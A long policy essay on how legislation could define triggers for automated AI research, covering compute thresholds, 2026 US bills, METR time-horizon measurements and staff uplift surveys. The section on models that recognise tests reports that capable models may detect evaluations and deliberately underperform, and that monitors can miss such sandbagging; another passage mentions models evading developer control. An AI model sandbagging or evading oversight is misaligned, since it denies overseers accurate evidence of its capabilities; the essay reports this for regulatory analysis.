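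This matters less for the largest developers, because they keep training bigger models and will stay above the threshold. But a threshold they have all passed can't show which of them has automated its research. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One rents its model to customers. The other keeps its model in-house and runs 50,000 copies day and night to design and test the next one. SB 53 counts the computing power used to train and modify a model, so the two companies look the same. The EU also counts computing power used to generate artificial training data, which captures a little of what the second company is doing. But neither law counts the computing power that AI systems use to design experiments or write code.

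Unreleased models are the other large gap. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, so a model used only in-house needs no public report. The EU's Act mainly covers models placed on the European market. It excludes research and development before that point, and its preamble describes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Using a model to build its successor might not qualify for that exception, since the successor will be a product. Still, a company that kept its best research model to itself could reasonably argue that most of the Act did not yet apply to it.

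Computing power is still worth keeping in the law because it works well for deciding which companies a regulator should watch, even though it is a poor way to decide when one of them has reached a new stage.

### Proposals that name automated research

In 2025, METR asked the US government to lead the writing of formal standards for how and when developers should measure automated AI research. The main proposals of 2026 take up the idea in different ways.

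In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing of every model above a computing-power threshold. Testers would examine cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and "automated R&D that could accelerate these other risks". The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of the four areas. Automated research would thus be treated the same way as the other three dangers, although Amodei includes it because it could make them arrive sooner.

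By October, automated research seems to have lost some of this standing. Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill that its spokesperson said represented the company's June proposals. But the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Politico's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Automated research is not among these grounds, so even if testers still had to assess it, the government could not block a model solely because it could do all of a company's research.

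ARI's blueprint covers automated research in the most detail. It would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would have to set thresholds for automated research in its safety framework and state how it would respond when a model crosses them. The government would set minimum standards for the framework and check whether the developer followed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now set thresholds of this kind for themselves, and the blueprint would make such thresholds binding.

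Covered developers would also report on research automation every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI modelled these reports on listed companies' filings to the US financial regulator. The main figures would be ones an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power spent on autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews. Companies' own estimates of hours saved would only supplement them. The filings would be confidential, and ARI promises that no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the plan in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

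The Institute for Progress would like companies to publish even more, including how much computing power they use for experiments designed by AI systems and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. But it recommends against requiring these disclosures by law, and would limit new legal mandates to matters such as risk management, incidents and whistleblower protection. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to develop thresholds for automated research as guidelines. If a company crossed one, the government would consider ways to shift the company's resources towards safety research and wider use of existing AI.

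ARI has the better argument on disclosure, at least if the goal is a trigger. A trigger works only if every covered company reports the same quantity in the same way, and ARI is right that developers have an incentive to keep this evidence private. Voluntary figures may be enough for researchers who want to follow a trend. The Institute's caution makes more sense for the thresholds, since nobody has yet shown which value of which figure indicates danger.

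### Where federal action stands

Congress has not passed any of these proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The Trump administration has acted without waiting for Congress. In a June essay, Amodei welcomed an executive order as a step "incrementally towards a greater role for government in AI". According to ARI, the administration now regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, so outsiders can't tell whether research automation is among them. Release controls also do little about a model that a company uses only for its own research. A White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

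The bill closest to a research automation trigger is the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026. As the Institute for Progress quotes it, a developer would have to file a report if one of its in-house models, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This would tie a duty to a specific indicator, and it would apply before release. But the wording is loose. The bill gives no figure for "materially", and on an ordinary reading several companies' models have already met that standard. "When unprompted" could make the trigger much narrower. If it means that nobody asked the model to do the research, it could exclude nearly all research automation today, since staff normally give the models their goals.

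The FRONTIER Act, which has had more attention, grew out of a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described that draft in June. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the bill on 23 July, with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its rules on internal use largely repeat the state laws, requiring a published framework, confidential summaries to the Department of Commerce and incident reports within 72 hours.

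By early December, three serious bills were under consideration, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

The third, the SAFE AI Act, is the most relevant here. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal and external use. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and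 colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. As they describe the draft, though, CAISI could choose whether to use its powers, whereas a trigger would require action once a company passed a stated point. Officials under pressure from industry might prefer to keep that choice.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have given estimates of 2028 or earlier for the full automation of AI research.

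## Measuring what AI systems can do alone

A drafter who wanted to quantify "materially" in the AI Incident Reporting Act would probably look first at benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. A company can run a benchmark as soon as it finishes training a model, before the model does any research, and an outside body can run the same benchmark on a competitor's model.

### Two research benchmarks

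RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, contains seven research engineering problems. In one of them, an AI agent receives a script that further trains an existing language model, and must make the script run as fast as possible without changing the result. The agent can edit, run and time the script as often as it likes within the time limit. The original script scores 0 and a solution that an expert prepared in advance scores 1, so a better solution scores above 1. In 2024 the best AI agents outscored human experts across the seven problems when both had two hours, and fell slightly behind when both had eight.

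Claude Mythos Preview has since achieved a 52-fold speedup in a similar test by Anthropic, so the experts have probably lost their lead on this kind of work.

CORE-Bench, from researchers at Princeton University, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published result. In the hardest version, the agent receives a paper's code and data but no instructions for running them. It has to install the right software, work out which program to run, fix whatever breaks, and answer questions about the output, such as how accurate a trained model was. It passes a task only if every answer is right. In 2024 the best agent passed 21% of these tasks. In December 2025 the benchmark's creators declared it solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%.

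A law could no longer use CORE-Bench as a trigger, because any frontier model should now score near the maximum. Most benchmarks reach this point within a year or two. METR devised the time horizon partly to avoid this, by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale with no maximum.

### Deriving the time horizon

The organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on its tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person took 4 hours and another took 9, the task counts as √(4 × 9) = 6 hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. One task took programmers about eight hours,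 according to the newsletter Understanding AI. They had to rewrite software for trade executions to use custom code for graphics chips, without losing any of its functions.

METR then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from 1 hour to 2 counts as the same step as going from 8 to 16. It can be written as

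*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the length at which that chance is 50%, and *k* reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 75% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 25% of 64-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 16 and *k* = 0.8 fits these figures almost exactly, so the 50% time horizon is 16 hours. At the 80% time horizon, *p*(*t*) = 0.8, so (*t*/16)^0.8 = 0.25 and *t* is about 2.8 hours. The model's time horizon under a statute could therefore be 16 hours or about 2.8 hours, depending on which success rate the statute specifies.

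The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to be how long the model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance at each one. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

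One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% time horizon. A company could therefore improve its model and drop back below a legal threshold based on the 80% figure, even though that figure looks like the safer choice because a company can delegate more to a model that usually succeeds. Time horizons at higher success rates cannot be measured in practice. For the model in the example, the formula gives a 99% time horizon of about three minutes, but METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure this properly.

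### METR's latest figures

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*. When METR posted the result on its website in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were at the very long end of the range, so the upper limit of 55 hours reflects the shortage of long tasks more than the model's ability.

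*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This weaker model's interval contains the stronger model's entire interval. METR can rank the two with more confidence than this overlap suggests, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. But a legal threshold depends on the absolute time horizon, which remains uncertain.

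METR updated its tasks in November, and the new set includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

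A doubling time of 3.6 months is much faster than the long-run trend. In January, a METR author still put the doubling time at six to seven months and stood by a forecast that AI would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Going from a 40-hour week to a 160-hour month takes two doublings. At 3.6 months each, AI would reach the 160-hour month by about the middle of 2027.

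### How measurement error would move a legal date

Suppose a statute had set its threshold at a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, and a regulator had tried in March 2026 to predict when the duty would begin. Suppose too that time horizons double every 105 days, slightly faster than the November figure. A model with a time horizon of *h* hours is then 105 × log₂(160/*h*) days away from the threshold. The table applies this formula to METR's estimate for Mythos Preview and to both ends of the estimate's interval, counting from mid-March.

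| True time horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Days to threshold | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.2 | 445 | June 2027 |
| 16 hours | 3.3 | 349 | February 2027 |
| 55 hours | 1.5 | 162 | August 2026 |

The interval alone moves the date by about nine months. The November figures suggest that 55 hours was too high, because otherwise GPT-6 Astra would have been a step backwards. However, METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. A regulator relying on the 55-hour figure would have started the duty in August, three months before the better measurement came out.

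In practice, a regulator would test each new model rather than extrapolate from a single result. This avoids forecasting error, but each measurement has its own uncertainty interval, which is widest for the most capable models.

The choice of method also affects when a legal duty would begin. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how uncertainty about the human times affects the results. METR leaves out attempts in which a person failed, although a failure after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Counting the failures raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the legal date forward by about 37 to 58 days. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, which would move the date by about 126 days in either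 direction. If the statute named the 80% success rate instead of the 50% rate, the duty would begin about 260 days later for a model with the curve in the earlier example. A statute would have to settle all of this in advance or leave it to the testing body, in which case a statistical decision may determine when a company has legal duties. METR has already corrected its published figures once, in March 2026, after finding a mistake in its curve fitting.

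The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. METR's tasks therefore give better evidence that AI systems are improving quickly than that a particular model has passed a particular task length.

Even the trend in AI time horizons assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but it rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. There are too few tasks between 16 and 160 hours to show how hard that tenfold increase is.

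### Why a time horizon threshold is still attractive

The main argument for testing what AI systems can do alone is that the results can come before the company puts a model to work, whereas measures of the pace of progress lag behind the research. METR is trying to shorten its evaluation, which takes at least one to two weeks and would just about fit into Anthropic's 14-day wait for new frontier models.

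Time horizons are also comparable across companies because they use the same tasks and the same human timings for everyone. If one developer reports that AI writes 90% of its code and another reports 70%, the two may be counting code differently. Legislators can also understand a time horizon without knowing anything about machine learning, because it is measured in units of time.

METR currently chooses which models to evaluate and publishes time horizons only for public ones. After an update in May 2026, its page still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A legal trigger would need compulsory tests of every covered developer's best internal model and enough staff to run them on time.

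### Running out of tasks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass so many of its tasks that their scores no longer show which is better. For a time horizon, saturation means that the task length at which a model's estimated success rate is 50% is longer than most of the tasks tested. One or two tasks can then change the result a lot. *How to game the METR plot* made this criticism when the leading models had time horizons in a range of task lengths that contained only 14 tasks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview completed two out of three research tasks that would take an expert over 40 hours, and infers that its time horizon is probably above 40 hours. If the model had failed one more of those tasks, the same reasoning would have suggested a time horizon below 40 hours.

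Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR has begun to add them, but they are expensive. To time three experts on each of 20 month-long tasks, an evaluator would have to pay for 9,600 hours of skilled work, nearly five years for one person, before testing any AI system. Some of the experts would fail. Evaluators can instead estimate how long people would take, but then the legal threshold depends on a guess. And if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks will need to be ten times as long in a year.

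### Dependence on the test setup

An AI model needs a surrounding program, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect the model's score. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% with the scaffold that the benchmark's creators built. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, it scored 78%, which rose to 95% after the creators corrected errors in the grading. Under a law with a 70% threshold, the same model would have gone from below the threshold to above it within a few days.

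The amount of computing power a model may use on each task has a similar effect. METR tries several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, which helps. But the developer usually knows best how to get good results from its model, and under a legal trigger it would have reason not to share that knowledge. A statute could require the test to use the same tools as the developer's own researchers, which would be easy to check against the developer's records.

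### Tidy tasks and real research

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can usually score them. Most research is messier. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. Time horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

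OpenAI's internal figures suggest that agents' time horizons may be much shorter on AI research than on METR's tasks. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Their success rate was already below half at around three hours, while GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

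*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) makes a similar comparison at the 80% success rate. Naam converts models' scores on a capability index, which merges many benchmarks, into time horizons and finds them 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because any human help counts as a failure in OpenAI's data and, as Naam discusses, some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. But even if the gap were half as large, a 160-hour threshold on METR's tasks would correspond to about a day of ordinary research work.

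Models also did poorly on tests of judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

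A company might therefore cross a time horizon threshold while people still direct nearly all of its research. A company could also automate much of its research while staying below the threshold, if it found a way to divide the work into short pieces that models with modest time horizons could do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however many of them a model solves, because many workers could share them out. Uplift studies, which measure people working with AI, test whether researchers actually get more done.

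### Models that recognise tests

A test result is hard to interpret if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says this is already a significant problem for tests of how models choose to behave, and warns that capable models "may also moderate their performance on other evaluations". METR has improved its automated monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance, but they can miss deliberate underperformance that looks like ordinary failure.

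A model that completes a 100-hour task without cheating has shown that it can do the task, whether or not it recognised the test, while a model that fails may have been unable to do the task or may have held back. A time horizon test can therefore give good evidence that a model is above a threshold, but weaker evidence that it is below one. To avoid a duty, a company would need evidence that its model is below the threshold.

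Held-out tasks, which the evaluator keeps secret, prevent a model from having seen the answers in training. METR already refuses to run its private tasks on services that would retain the data. For an unreleased model, however, the tasks may have to run on the developer's own computers, so the law would have to restrict what the company may keep. Secrecy also does little to prevent training on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that AI companies deliberately train their models in machine learning engineering and cybersecurity, the same fields that dominate METR's longer tasks. They have good commercial reasons to do so, but time horizons may rise faster than general research ability as a result.

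### Using the time horizon as an early warning

Most of these problems matter less if crossing the threshold only leads to closer scrutiny. A law could, for example, require a developer to start quarterly reporting and let outside assessors examine its research once it cannot rule out a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. The upper end of the interval would then determine whether a model had crossed the threshold. Mythos Preview, with an upper end of 55 hours, would have crossed it in March 2026, and Opus 4.6, with an upper end of 66 hours, about a month earlier.

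The rule would produce false alarms, but it would also give developers a reason to fund longer tasks, since a narrower interval could release them from its requirements. Starting quarterly reports nine months too early takes a company some staff time. Starting a slowdown nine months too early could lose the company its market position, and starting one nine months too late could let two or three doublings happen first.

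## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

People and models still do most AI research together, so a law might set its trigger by uplift, or how much AI speeds up researchers, instead of by what a model can do alone. There are three main ways to estimate uplift. A company can survey its staff, which is cheap but relies on their guesses. An experimenter can randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others, then compare how long the tasks take. This gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but it is slow and expensive. An analyst can also infer how much faster staff are working from something the company already counts, such as lines of code.

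### Trials with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR allowed AI on a random selection of them. Randomization should have made the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's report on a follow-up trial (METR 2026). The programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

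The measured slowdown is out of date, since the trial used models from early 2025 and some participants had little experience with AI tools. The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement still matters, because surveys depend on such beliefs. But in its report on a later survey, METR (2026) says it knows of no study other than this trial of 16 programmers that has compared self-reports with a field experiment on the same people.

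The follow-up trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

These figures are probably too low, because the developers who expected the most from AI tended to stay away. Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and more of these developers refused to take part than before. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

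A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours each and the other two to 1 hour each. The total falls from 100 hours to 74, a saving of 26%. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

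Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of about 20%, far below 2x, even with assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. But the trial lost the heaviest users of AI, and staff at AI companies are probably more like those users than like the developers who stayed.

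### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has published several surveys of how much its own models help its staff. The first to report a median speedup of about 2x was in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Anthropic asked 18 technical staff to each spend more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, and their median estimate was a 100% gain in productivity, or 2x. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same median.

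| Model | Survey published or held | Staff surveyed | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18, mostly among the heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 130, from across the research teams | Median about 4x |

The surveys don't show a clear trend, because Anthropic changed the sample as well as the model. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people who were not heavy users, which may have hidden an improvement. Anthropic reported that individual answers in that survey ranged from 1.3x to 8x. It expects that true uplift in March was somewhat below 4x.

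Even so, the 4x median would have been too high for Anthropic to rule out that the model had reached its old entry-level researcher threshold. For Opus 4.5, the company planned to rule this out only if the median uplift was below 3x and fewer than half of the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher. By March 2026, the threshold was no longer in force.

The February survey was more important as evidence for Anthropic's risk report that month than as an estimate of uplift. The report argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on asking the 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted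 the five people in the last two groups, some of whose other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It concluded that they had misread the question or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this evidence inadequate. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the survey would still have shown that nobody thought the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

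METR also objected to the survey's wording. Anthropic named the safety level at stake in the title and told staff in the introduction that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached it. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have pressured them to change their minds, though METR had no reason to think it had. One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a no.

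METR considered the sample size of 16 a minor problem. It worried more about whether people's estimates match reality, because of what it had seen in its own trial. A larger survey would reduce random error but would not help if most staff overestimated or underestimated the model in the same way. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because months of public use and its own tests had given no sign that Opus 4.6 could automate research in any important field.

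Anthropic's next survey only partly improved on these points. Anthropic asked 18 people whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. The company published these answers without following up, though it suspected that talking with the respondents would have lowered their estimates.

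It did follow up on early claims by staff that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Asking for examples and checking them is slower than asking for a multiplier, but it gives an assessor something to verify.

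### From faster tasks to faster research

Because of Amdahl's law, even an accurate measurement of how much faster people finish tasks would not show how much faster research moves. Suppose that AI makes a share *s* of the work run *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *s*, and the faster part takes *s*/*k*. The whole project therefore runs

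1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

times faster. If AI speeds up 80% of the work 10 times, the project runs about 3.6 times faster. If it speeds up half the work without limit, the project runs only 2 times faster.

A project can reach a 2x overall speedup only if *s* × (1 − 1/*k*) is at least one half, where *s* is the share of the work AI helps with and *k* is how many times faster it makes that work. AI would have to help with about 56% of the work if *k* is 10, 67% if *k* is 4, and all of it if *k* is 2.

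The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, but AI changes which tasks they choose. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a normal five-day week's work in three days, then spends the other two days building dashboards that would have taken 20 days by hand. Without AI, all of this would have taken 25 days instead of 5, which looks like an uplift of 5x. But if the dashboards are worth only one day of ordinary work, the researcher has produced six days' worth of value in five days, an uplift of 1.2x.

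METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Seven people claimed to produce at least 10 times as much value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the lowest gains of any group.

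METR suggests that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may judge it more accurately than the staff doing the work. This seems sensible for a legal measure too, although managers might be less impartial if they knew that a high answer would bring new legal duties.

### Eight times as much code

Inferring the speedup from output avoids relying on people's own estimates. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The baseline is also unclear, because elsewhere the article reporting this figure compares current output with that of 2021–2025. Output was already rising in 2025, so including that year should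 produce a smaller multiple.

In a note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up the rest of their work. In his simplest model, the value of research is proportional to

*C*^β × *N*^(1−β)

where *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If *C* rises 8-fold and *N* stays the same, value rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.

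This is more than the maximum under Amdahl's law when AI speeds up half the work. That formula assumes a project needs a fixed amount of code, whereas in Kwa's model extra code can partly make up for other work. A researcher might write programs to test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

Kwa's evidence for this is the eightfold rise in code. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would let them do only twice as much of both, so an eightfold rise would make no sense. But this holds only if researchers spend their time sensibly and new code is as useful as old code. A sceptic could conclude from the same rise that most of the additional code adds very little.

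The estimate of overall uplift changes little when Kwa varies how easily code can replace other work. It is about 2.75x if code is a poor replacement and 2.9x if it is a good one. In the first case, researchers would cut coding to 17% of their time, so each hour of coding must have become 23 times as productive to yield 8 times as much code. In the second, they would spend 83% of their time coding, and each hour would only need to be 4.8 times as productive. A company could find out which case is closer to the truth by recording how its researchers spend their time.

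The estimate depends far more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa set it at one half because that was roughly the median answer among people he asked. The simplest model gives a speedup of 2x if the share was a third and 3.5x if it was 60%.

Uplift also depends on how valuable the new code is. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and Kwa estimates that this alone would reduce uplift to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In the 2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent rise in output, since AI was already writing most of the code when output was only 2.5 times the baseline. His best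 guess for uplift is about 2.5x.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush found a 2x uplift plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from one number. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the company has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's simplest model would then give an uplift of 1.6x.

Rush's objection is hard to overcome for a legal threshold of 2x, because reasonable assumptions about the same figure can put a company above or below it. An assessor inside the company could narrow the range by checking how much of a random sample of code was ever used. Kwa guesses that doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of around 3.5x, so even his figure of 2.5x would not be enough.

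### What a "2x uplift" threshold would have to specify

A statute would first have to define whose work counts. Anthropic's figures for code per person cover anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months, so if its sales staff began writing small programs, average output could fall without any researcher slowing down. A survey of heavy AI users would instead overstate how much AI speeds up researchers as a whole. The law could define the group as all staff who mainly do AI research or research engineering, and require a random sample of them.

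It would also have to specify which tasks count and what "twice as much" means. Redwood Research distinguishes between AI help that is as useful as having everyone work twice as fast and help as useful as having twice as many staff. Doubling the staff is much less valuable, so a company would reach 2x sooner under the second definition. Redwood criticised Anthropic for not explaining which of these its 4x figure meant, and guessed that Mythos Preview was as useful as making staff work about 1.55 times as fast. The most relevant definition for a trigger is probably how much faster staff would have to work without AI to produce research of the same value. This definition would exclude most of the benefit of the dashboards in the earlier example.

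The choice of baseline alone could decide the result. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, both compared with having no AI. Compared with the tools of March 2025, the estimated uplift in March 2026 was therefore about 1.5x. A statute that set a 2x threshold without naming a baseline would let the company choose between the 2x and 1.5x figures.

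Uplift is hardest to test once nobody works without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks, and trials that assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing. An employer can run trials more easily because it can assign staff to take part and choose their tasks, so they can't withhold any. If 25 researchers worked without AI for two weeks and AI had doubled their productivity, the company would lose about 25 weeks of one researcher's current output, a small loss for a large developer.

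Such a trial might be precise enough. With the same relative precision as METR's results for its new developers, a true uplift of 2x would have an interval from about 1.8x to 2.3x. But two weeks is too short to judge whether the research was any good. Researchers who haven't written code by hand for a year may also be slower without AI than they used to be, which would exaggerate the uplift.

A more practical method would be to compare each new model with the one before it. Staff would probably accept working with the older model, since most participants in the Opus 4.5 survey said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, the tool they used it through. If four successive models each gave an uplift of 1.2x over the previous one, the combined uplift would be about 2.1x. Errors would also compound, so if each trial overstated the uplift by 5%, the total would be about 22% too high.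 The trials would also miss improvements to Claude Code if both groups used the same version.

This method still needs an estimate of the first model's uplift over no AI at all, which would have to come from a survey or a guess. A law could avoid that by measuring uplift relative to the models in use on the day it took effect, and setting a lower threshold to account for the help researchers already had.

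## Company records as evidence of automation

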